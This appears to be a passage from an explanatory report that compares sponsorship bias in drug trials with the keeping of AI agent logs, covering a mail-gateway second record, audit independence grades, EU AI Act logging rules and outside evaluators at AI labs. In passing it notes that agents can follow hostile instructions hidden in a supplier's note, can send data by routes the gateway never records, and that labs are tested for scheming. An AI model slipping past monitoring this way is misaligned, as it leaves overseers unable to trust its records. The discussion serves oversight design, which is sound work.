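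The same trial data has several uses. Suppose a company tests a new antidepressant on 400 people for eight weeks. During the trial, someone has to watch the results for signs that the drug is hurting people. Afterwards, the company sends the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the company may sell the drug. Sales representatives also show doctors the published article. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, notes that companies also run trials after approval partly to produce marketing material. Merck's chief scientist described one such trial, of the painkiller Vioxx, as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

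Drug companies face stricter checks than most AI vendors. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* explains that they cannot market a drug until a regulator has accepted their evidence that it works. But a drug company may have far more money at stake in a single result, so the size of any bias in drug trials is a poor guide to its size in AI.

### How much better do sponsored products look?

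Sponsorship bias is the tendency of company-funded studies to favour the company's product more than other studies would. Lundh and colleagues measured it in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials. Each risk ratio below is the proportion of company-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the proportion of other studies with it.

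| | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to do so. The evidence on harms is too limited to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

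Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies were run worse than others. They found no difference in how researchers randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who gets which treatment. These standard checks therefore could not explain why sponsored studies were more favourable. They assess how well researchers ran a study, but not whether it compared the drug with a strong rival or whether the company left other trials unpublished.

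Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Her claim is stronger than the review's own ratings, which were moderate for the evidence on results and low for the evidence on conclusions. Companies may also invest in drugs they have good reason to expect will work, which would make their trials' results more favourable even if every trial were fair.

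Oostrom separated the two explanations by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved. A company's skill at picking good drugs cannot explain this difference, because the drugs were the same.

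The effect was also larger for drugs with more prescriptions. Companies may have had more reason to seek good results for those drugs, but good results may also have led to more prescriptions.

### Antidepressants in journals and in the FDA's files

Selective publication means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. It is hard to measure because unpublished trials are hard to find. However, the FDA requires companies to register every trial they intend to use to support an application, and to fix the methods of analysis beforehand. They must then submit the results, including raw data that the FDA's statisticians can reanalyse.

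*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in articles that Turner and colleagues thought gave a positive impression, and only three were published as not positive.

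A doctor who read every article would therefore have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, when the true share across all trials was 51%. Unpublished trials and misleading articles contributed about equally to the difference. If the 11 misleading articles had reported their trials as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 published trials would have been positive, or 73%.

The drugs worked better than placebo, a dummy treatment, even in the FDA's complete data. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the published articles exaggerated it by about a third. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals than in the FDA's data.

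Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The trials were certainly missing, and the companies had a commercial interest in their absence, but the comparison does not prove that this interest was the cause.

A follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. They overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

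The improvement varied by drug. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, while the researchers found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. With only four drugs in the sample, one or two companies' practices could account for much of the change.

### How a trial can favour its sponsor

A company can choose a weak treatment as the comparator for its drug. Suppose a new drug helps 50% of patients, one established drug helps 55% and another helps 40%. A trial against the 40% drug will probably favour the new one, however carefully the company runs it. Oostrom found that companies tend to choose less effective comparators. This may have inflated the Cochrane figures, but not her own estimate of 49%, because she compared trials that tested the same pairs of treatments.

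Like drug companies that sponsor trials, AI vendors choose what to compare their product with when they run an experiment. GitHub's researchers compared programmers who had its AI assistant with programmers who had none, so the experiment could not show whether the assistant was better than a competitor's.

Outcome switching means highlighting a result other than the one the researchers had said they would use to judge the trial. A depression trial may measure mood, sleep, anxiety and much else. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. In all 11 misleading antidepressant articles, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the planned outcome. Nine articles left that outcome out, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

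A vendor would be switching outcomes if it agreed to judge a trial of its assistant by hours saved and then reported only how much employees liked the assistant. Microsoft was not switching outcomes in this sense when it redefined assisted hours, because it announced the change and had not promised to judge Copilot by the old definition.

Non-publication may contribute most to the advantage of sponsored drugs. When Oostrom added the unpublished trials she could find, the advantage fell by 20%. Many more are probably missing, and if they resemble the ones she found, including them would reduce the advantage by 50% to 90%, depending on how many there are. Dose, trial length and patient type explained only about 4% of the advantage, but that estimate is very imprecise and she could not observe every feature of a trial.

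The AI equivalent of selectively publishing clinical trials would be a vendor that studies ten customers and publishes only the three best results. An event that was never logged in an audit log is a different problem, because an unpublished trial still leaves documents that a regulator or court can demand.

In ghostwriting, a company or a writer it pays drafts an article, and the named authors lend it their reputations without making clear to readers who drafted it. A well-known example is Study 329, in which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents. The drug did not beat placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the trial's original plan, though it did on four others. The company hired a writer to draft the article, which appeared in 2001 under 22 other names and called the drug effective. The article credited the writer only with editorial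 assistance.

An internal company document about Study 329 from 1998 contains advice against seeking a statement in paroxetine's official labelling that the drug had not been shown to work in adolescents, because this would be commercially unacceptable. The document concerned the labelling, not the article, but it shows that sales influenced what the company was willing to say about the trial. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to charges that included promoting paroxetine for people under 18, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs.

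A customer success story that the vendor drafts and the customer signs would be closely equivalent to ghostwriting if readers didn't learn who wrote it. A log that a harness writes about itself is not ghostwritten, since nobody is pretending that someone else wrote it.

### What sponsors do well

Many of these trials would not exist without company money. Oostrom cites estimates that industry pays for 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at the registered studies of newly approved drugs. Companies alone sponsored 44.6% of the studies for drugs approved in 2016 and 80.4% of the studies for drugs approved in 2024, although the share fluctuated in between.

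Companies also have the staff and experience to run large trials well, which may explain their better blinding. A 2018 study of a European trial register found that companies reported results more often than academic institutions, charities and hospitals, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting*. Companies sometimes promise the FDA further studies as a condition of approval, or are required to carry them out. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned, and that most of the results were public.

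It is also unclear whether letting a company analyse its own data makes the results more favourable. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. They favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials where only company staff analysed the data and 87% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

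Readers could give less weight to sponsored trials, and Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors do. But doctors who discount every sponsored trial by the same amount will also underrate drugs that really are better. Outsiders need some way to tell those drugs from ones that only look better because of who paid for the trial.

### Registration and compulsory results

Trial registration means listing a trial, and the outcome that will decide whether it succeeded, in a public database before the first patient joins. Anyone can then see if the trial never appears in a journal, or if the article highlights a different outcome. An AI vendor could register the metrics for a customer trial in the same way.

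In 2005, leading medical journals began to require trial registration as a condition of publication, and the number of registered trials rose by 73% in five months. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after that year. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. Registration probably helped, but it does not explain the whole change. Lawsuits and growing criticism made selective publication riskier over the same period, and in 2007 the United States passed a law requiring many trials to publish their results. Turner and colleagues note that many journals that officially require registration still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

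American law generally gives researchers a year after a trial ends to post its results on a government website. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered by the law had no posted results. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA's commissioner said that companies were "far too often" suppressing unfavourable results, but the figure doesn't show that, because it includes publicly funded trials and nobody has shown that the missing results were worse than the rest. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that the FDA did not disclose which period it had examined.

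The penalties have rarely been a threat. According to Narayan and colleagues, the FDA had issued only four notices of noncompliance and collected no fines by 2021. It has since sent more letters, most recently to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

Reporting of European trial results improved quickly once outsiders drew attention to it. The 2018 study had found that only 49.5% of 7,274 trials had reported results, whether on time or late. A new law took effect in 2022, and a research team later checked the first 234 trials whose results were due under it. Bruckner reports in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that 116 had published on time, 20 had published late and 98 had published nothing substantive. The team also found 47 supposed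 results documents that omitted a main outcome, the number of participants or both.

After health groups complained, the European Medicines Agency promised email reminders and closer monitoring in its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (July 2026). According to Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026), by November the agency was publishing figures showing that fewer than 10% of trials with results due were missing them. An independent dashboard gives a different rate, perhaps because outsiders cannot see which trials have had their deadlines extended.

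Bruckner praised the agency for publishing the share of trials that had reported results. The number of published results would have risen even if compliance was getting worse. But regulators still do not seem to check what the documents contain, so an empty document can improve the compliance rate, much as a useless Copilot summary adds to assisted hours.

In April 2026, Britain began requiring a summary of results within 12 months for new trials of medicines, according to the Health Research Authority, which oversees research there. It is too early to judge the rule's effect. The authority reported in *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) that two thirds of studies that finished in 2023, before the rule, had neither published results nor told the authority that they had.

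### Letting outsiders reanalyse the data

A published summary still depends on how the sponsor chose to classify and add up what happened to each patient. In 2015, independent researchers published a new analysis of Study 329, a trial of paroxetine, using individual patient records obtained from GSK. They found that paroxetine was no more effective than placebo and that it had caused serious harm. The original article had put some suicidal behaviour under the heading "emotional lability". An AI log could be misleading in the same way if it recorded an unauthorised deletion as a routine file update, because someone searching for unauthorised actions would not find the entry.

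This remedy works only if researchers can get the data and have time to use it. The reanalysis of Study 329 came 14 years after the original article. Only five of the 409 highly cited industry trials had made their data available to others outright, though some of the rest offered another route to it. Privacy is a good reason for caution, because a few details may be enough to identify a patient with a rare disease. The European Medicines Agency compromises by publishing clinical data that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug.

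### Who sees the results during a trial

Registration and publication help readers after a trial has finished. While it is running, a data monitoring committee can protect patients without giving the sponsor early results. It is a small group, usually of doctors and at least one statistician, who have no part in running the trial and no significant financial stake in the outcome. Committees are most common in large trials of drugs for serious diseases. The FDA has published guidance on them since 2006, and they typically work like this:

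1. Before the trial starts, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter. It sets out when the committee will meet and what results would justify stopping early.
2. Doctors record how each patient is doing without knowing whether that patient is taking the drug or the placebo.
3. A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team uses the secret list of who received what to produce unblinded results, which compare the two groups.
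4. The committee first holds an open session, where the sponsor's staff can discuss recruitment and missing data but not the difference between the groups.
5. The sponsor's staff leave, and the committee studies the unblinded results with the statistician.
6. The committee advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures. The sponsor makes the final decision.

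| | Combined results for all patients | Results for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Committee and its statistician | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsor's trial managers | Yes | No |
| Sponsor's commercial staff | Not usually | No |
| Doctors and patients in the trial | Not usually | No |

Individual emergencies are an exception. If a patient has a serious and unexpected reaction, a doctor or a member of the sponsor's safety staff may find out what that patient was taking. This reveals one patient's treatment but doesn't show whether the drug is doing better than the placebo overall.

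Commercial staff who saw early results could press for a change to the main outcome, end the trial while the drug was ahead, or tell investors and doctors about a benefit that might not last. Even an honest manager who knew the results might run the rest of the trial differently. If the results reached patients, those who suspected they were taking a placebo might drop out.

Giving a company's staff early trial results can go wrong, as it did at the American company Orexigen. Its trial of about 8,900 people tested whether the obesity drug Contrave raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. At the first planned analysis, 35 patients taking the drug and 59 taking the placebo had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or a death from heart disease. The FDA needed these figures to decide on approval, so some of the company's staff were allowed to see them. In March 2015 Orexigen made them public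 through a patent, and its share price jumped. By the next analysis there had been 55 more cases among patients taking the drug and 43 more among those taking the placebo, so the apparent benefit had largely disappeared. The trial ended early without settling whether the drug was safe for the heart.

Oversight worked better in Pfizer's trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that the drug would be one of the most important of its generation. Two days later, the monitoring committee advised the company to stop the trial because 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it. Pfizer stopped it the same day. The chief executive could praise the drug sincerely because he did not have the results, and the committee could act on them without considering the share price.

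Sponsors usually appoint and pay the committee's members, which is uncomfortably close to the arrangement that produced false audits in Gujarat. The members' reputations, the charter and the regulator's later access to the raw data give some protection. The committee can keep commercial staff from seeing the results, as a deployer could with an AI log, but it cannot detect events, such as a heart attack, that the trial's doctors did not record.

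## How can oversight records be kept apart from value reports?

A data monitoring committee keeps a drug company's salespeople away from early trial results. A firm that buys an AI agent can restrict access to its logs in a similar way, but it also has to catch events that nobody recorded.

Suppose a moving company uses an AI agent to email quotes to customers. Each quote lists the customer's address, moving date and belongings, so a quote sent to the wrong person could help a burglar. The vendor charges $2 for every quote the agent sends, so it wants the agent to send many quotes and the moving company to believe that they went well.

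The company could separate oversight from sales in five steps:

1. Before the agent starts work, the company decides which events to record and how long to keep them.
2. A mail gateway outside the agent's control keeps a second record.
3. The company stores both records where the vendor cannot delete them.
4. Anyone who writes a value report works from a read-only copy.
5. The vendor publishes every change in how it defines a metric.

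### What to record, and for how long

The company should write its list of events before anyone knows how well the agent performs, because a manager who has seen the results can find a sensible reason to leave out almost any event. Researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance for the same reason.

The list should include events that value reports rarely need, such as failed attempts, retries, quotes that employees had to correct, and changes to the agent's permissions or to the logging itself. For each email, the company needs the time, the recipient, a hash of the attached quote and a reference to the approval. It also needs an ID that appears in every system that handles the email, because otherwise nobody can match the entries later. Essential details are easy to leave out. Zhao and colleagues point out that the seven minimum audit fields in AIMS, a draft internet standard for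 AI agents, include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

How long to keep the records depends on how long problems take to surface. If customers have a year to claim for damaged furniture, a log kept for only 180 days will be gone before some disputes begin. Keeping entries for 18 months takes little storage if they leave out the text of the emails. At 500 bytes an entry and 200 emails a day, each log takes up about 37 megabytes a year.

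The company's compliance officer should approve the list and any later change to it, not the operations manager who bought the agent.

### A second record at the mail gateway

If an email was never entered in the agent's log, sealing the log won't expose the omission, so the company also needs a record kept by a separate system. All of the company's outgoing email passes through a server called a gateway, which can record the time, recipient and attachment hash of each message. The company's IT staff run the gateway, and neither the agent nor the vendor can alter its record. If one vendor supplies both the agent and the email service, as Microsoft can, the company needs a gateway from another supplier.

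Zhao and colleagues suggest two improvements. The gateway can record which program sent each email, which helps distinguish the agent from an employee using the same account. It can also check for a valid approval before it delivers anything. That would stop unapproved quotes as well as record them, although a fault in the approval system would then hold up every quote. People who have to approve every email may start approving them without reading, so Zhao and colleagues would let one approval cover a defined batch.

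An agent that can use a web browser could send information without the gateway recording it, for example by pasting a quote into an online form or sharing a link to a file. The company can reduce this risk by giving the agent no other mail account and blocking websites it doesn't need. This is harder when the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the company can't see all of its network traffic. In that case, the company should claim only to have a record of every email sent through its own mail system, not of everything the agent sent.

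A second record also creates a second copy of personal data. The gateway can store a hash of each quote instead of the quote itself, which is enough to show whether the attachment was the one a person approved. Hashing protects email addresses less well, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for matches. The company therefore also has to restrict access to the gateway's record.

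The company keeps both records in write-once storage that it controls, where nobody can delete an entry until its retention period ends. Because a customer may have a legal right to earlier erasure, the company can encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key. Destroying the key makes the entries unreadable without removing them from the sequence. Each week the company also sends the latest hash of both records to its insurer, so that its own staff can't replace them without being detected.

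### One day's counts

The company learns much more by matching individual entries than by comparing totals. On one day, the agent's log and the gateway each list 200 emails to customers, and the vendor bills for 190 quotes, or $380. These totals look reasonable because follow-up messages are free.

| In the agent's log? | At the gateway? | On the bill? | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
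| Yes | Yes | Yes | 180 | Quotes sent and charged for |
| Yes | Yes | No | 12 | Free follow-up messages |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 | Delayed or failed emails, or another route |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | Failed attempts, correctly left off the bill |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Quotes missing from the vendor's log |
| No | Yes | No | 6 | Unlogged emails from the agent or an employee |
| No | No | Yes | 3 | Duplicate or mistaken charges |

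The email totals from the agent's log and the gateway match only by coincidence. Eight emails that left the company are missing from the log, and the log lists eight others that never passed through the gateway.

The two quotes that the vendor billed for but did not log deserve the most attention. The vendor's software must have recorded them somewhere for the vendor to charge for them. A fault in the logging code is still the most likely cause, because the vendor gains little by hiding an ordinary quote. If the entries missing over several months were mostly quotes sent to the wrong person, the vendor would clearly benefit from the omissions, but that alone would not prove what caused them.

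The company can check which program sent the six emails that only the gateway recorded. Suppose employees sent four of them from the agent's account. The agent then sent 196 of the emails that passed through the gateway, and its log is missing two of those, or about 1%.

The vendor logged and billed five quotes that are missing from the gateway's record for that day. Some may have been waiting in a queue at midnight and will appear in the next day's record. If the others failed, the vendor owes the company $2 for each. If they reached customers by another route, the problem is more serious, because the company's second record does not cover everything the agent sends.

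The three failed attempts are reassuring because they show that the log includes failures. A log that never recorded one would be suspicious, especially if customers were complaining about quotes that hadn't arrived.

This comparison misses some distortions. All three records can match even when a quote has the wrong price. The vendor could also earn more by having the agent send two quotes where one would do, and the records would match for both. To detect the extra quotes, the company would have to compare the number of quotes with the number of customers and bookings.

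The main burden is staff time. If each of the 19 unexplained entries takes five minutes to investigate, the first day's work takes about an hour and a half. Staff can then write rules for common causes, such as delays around midnight. Each rule could also hide a real omission, so the compliance officer should approve the rules too. A small firm could instead check one randomly chosen day a week. This would probably catch a fault that lasted a month, but would have only a one in seven chance of catching one that lasted a day.

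### Value reports from a copy

Every night the company copies the matched records, without names and addresses, for anyone who wants to show what the agent is worth. The copy is read-only. The vendor's account manager and the company's operations manager can both use it to count quotes without having access to the oversight record. The copy adds less privacy risk than a full duplicate would, because it contains less detail and the company can delete it after a few months.

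Even with a read-only copy, people can still choose a flattering metric. Suppose the vendor starts counting follow-up messages as completed quotes too. On the day above, the number of completed quotes rises from 190 to 202, and the bill from $380 to $404, although the agent did nothing differently. The vendor should announce the change with its date and reason, and report the figures under both definitions for a few months. The company can check the effect by applying the old definition to its own copy. When assisted hours for past months rose in Microsoft's Copilot dashboard, customers could not do this from the dashboard's totals alone.

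Publishing a metric's new definition reveals the change but does not make it a good one, and a metric that was misleading from the start may never change. The company should therefore decide in advance what would count as failure, such as the agent not increasing bookings within six months.

### Cheaper arrangements

Many firms won't want to run the whole system, but they can buy parts of it if they know which problems each part solves.

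| Arrangement | What it prevents or reveals | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Export to the deployer's own store | The vendor deletes or rewrites old entries, or lets them expire | The vendor never recorded or exported the event |
| Separate access rights on one store | Sales or adoption staff edit the oversight record | The store's administrator edits it, or the vendor logs too little |
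| A contract duty to report gaps | The vendor keeps quiet about a gap it knows of | The vendor doesn't look for gaps, or breaks the contract unnoticed |
| A second record at the gateway | The agent sends email without logging it | The agent uses another route, or sends something harmful that everyone records |

Exporting the vendor's log to the deployer's own store is usually the best first step, because many products already offer it. The deployer then decides how long to keep the entries. If the vendor numbers each entry, the deployer can use gaps in the numbering to detect entries lost in transit, but not events the vendor never logged. The deployer should also check what the export contains. For example, Claude Cowork's event export omits the text of prompts by default.

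Separating access rights takes even fewer resources. An adoption manager can see counts, a compliance officer can see individual entries, and neither can delete anything. This works well against a manager who wants to remove unfavorable entries before a renewal meeting. It doesn't limit the vendor's choices, and in a firm of twelve people the same person may hold every role.

A contract can deal with vendors staying silent about gaps in their records, as happened when file names were missing from Copilot's audit log. It might require the vendor to report any gap within five working days of finding it, name the dates and events affected, and postpone deleting other records that could help fill it. The penalty should be for reporting late, because a vendor that has to pay for every gap it finds has a good reason not to look for them.

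None of these arrangements deals with a deployer that wants to show success. The operations manager could leave the hardest branch out of the trial, or ask employees to use their personal accounts to correct bad quotes so that the records show fewer corrections. The full design has the same weakness, because the company controls the gateway and the storage. The company's directors could have internal auditors report to them directly, or ask the insurer to choose the days for checking. The Gujarat experiment suggests that an auditor's next job should not depend on the manager being audited.

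### Grading an audit's independence

The moving company has a second record, but its own staff compare the two, and they may work for the manager who bought the agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) offers a way to describe such mixed cases, grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do the auditor and the audited AI share? | What is the evidence? |
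|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools or hosting, with a different version of the model | Logs that the vendor controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with outside checkpoints |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No AI model | Records from secured hardware that proves which software made them |

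Shared technology matters because companies increasingly use one AI agent to check another. Two agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, for example by both following a hostile instruction hidden in a supplier's note. Buying from several vendors helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

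An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three component grades. If a regulator appoints an excellent auditor who relies on the audited company's own model and the agent's account of itself, the grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one part of the audit.

The moving company would probably score 1 for control, because it operates the agent and checks it. It could score 3 for technology if it compares the records with a simple script that uses no AI. It would score 2 for evidence if the vendor signs its log and the insurer holds the checkpoints. The overall grade is therefore 1, and the company could raise it to 2 by hiring an outside auditor, but not by buying more secure hardware.

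A buyer should ask for all three grades, because the overall grade is only the lowest of them and leaves out useful information. Ghanem and Al-Bander used a mathematical model to calculate how well audits with each of the 64 possible combinations of grades would detect faults. In the worst case, two combinations with an overall grade of 1 did better than a grade of 2 on every question. Averaging the three grades would be worse than taking the lowest, because the average overstated an audit's strength in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

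Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same model to estimate how many missed faults an internal audit team would report if it relied on the vendor's logs and used a second AI agent from the same AI model family to check the first. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds. Of 1,000 faults that the first agent missed, the second would catch about 99, and the team would report about 59, or 5.9%.

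Other reasonable values for the last two assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors would find themselves, so real internal audits could catch more than 5.9% of faults. It applies only to faults that leave a trace in the vendor's logs, so the team in this model finds nothing if an operator rewrites those logs.

The model's results also suggest that hiring an outsider is not enough. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of faults in the worst case, even with signed logs. An internal team with unrelated technology and the strongest evidence catches and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less favourable assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander also chose the values behind these figures, and they plan to test the approach by planting faults in real systems.

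Even the best evidence grade does not show that a record covers everything it should. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A signature on one of those readings would be valid but would cover only the beginning of the page.

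They therefore want each important record to include a declared-scope field showing whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. For the moving company, the field might show that the gateway recorded all day, that the record covers email from the agent's account to outside addresses, and that it excludes internal email because the policy doesn't apply to it. If the gateway was down from two to three in the afternoon, nobody may use the record to draw conclusions about that hour. A declaration can be wrong or dishonest, but it gives an auditor something specific to check.

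### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that quotes prices for moving furniture would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants and emails the rejections probably would.

Four articles matter most here. The Act's "provider" is usually the vendor.

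| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |

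The default retention period for Copilot's audit entries is 180 days. That would be one to four days too short for logs from a high-risk system, which must be kept for at least six months. Other laws may require a different period.

These articles don't require anyone besides the vendor to keep a record of what its agent did. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Article 12 also doesn't require logs to reveal tampering. A vendor could therefore comply with Article 12 and still hold the only record and be able to rewrite it.

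None of the four articles forbids a vendor from using the logs for sales. Article 72 may make such use easier, because it gives the vendor a legal reason to collect performance data that its salespeople would also want. The main legal restriction comes from the EU's data protection law, which limits companies' use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for. That law could stop a vendor from using employees' prompts in its marketing, but it would not normally stop the vendor from advertising that its agent sent 200 emails, because that total identifies nobody.

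An amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 also postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, a deployer that wants better logs has to get them through its contract.

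Two draft standards should eventually provide the technical detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements for logging events and a model for organising the information. It reached its final draft in 2026. *prEN 18229-1*, from the European committee on AI standards (CEN/CLC/JTC 21), covers logging for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into use. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes both as serving Article 12.

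The European committee plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and its version of the international standard two weeks later. That schedule would give companies about six months to apply the standards before the first high-risk duties begin. The published summaries do not mention commercial use of logs, so there is no sign yet that either standard will restrict it. The standards bodies could still add a useful requirement without banning commercial use. Zhao and colleagues propose that guidance call for each deployment to name a second writer to record every important kind of action, and to compare the two records routinely.

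### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A moving company can route an agent's email through a gateway, but it can't observe how the vendor trains its models or monitors them internally. Only someone with access inside the vendor can check those records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors such access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

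Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. It pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, which fits that principle less well. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the arrangement and said that pooled or government funding would be better.

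OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the first programme appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

The non-profit Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour:

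- **Pay:** Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace.
- **Access:** Its staff can use a handful of models and read selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
- **Staff:** OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Publication:** OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
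- **Disputes:** Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

Transluce may tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Disclosing this stops readers from mistaking a limited inspection for a complete one, though it doesn't fill the gaps. A declared-scope field works in much the same way.

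Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

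This rule has an innocent purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a trade secret. But it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account of a missing log out of the report if Apollo can't find other evidence, and there may be none when a log is missing. By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

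*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify when an assessor finds that the company's own safety figures are wrong, since customers may be relying on those figures in the meantime.

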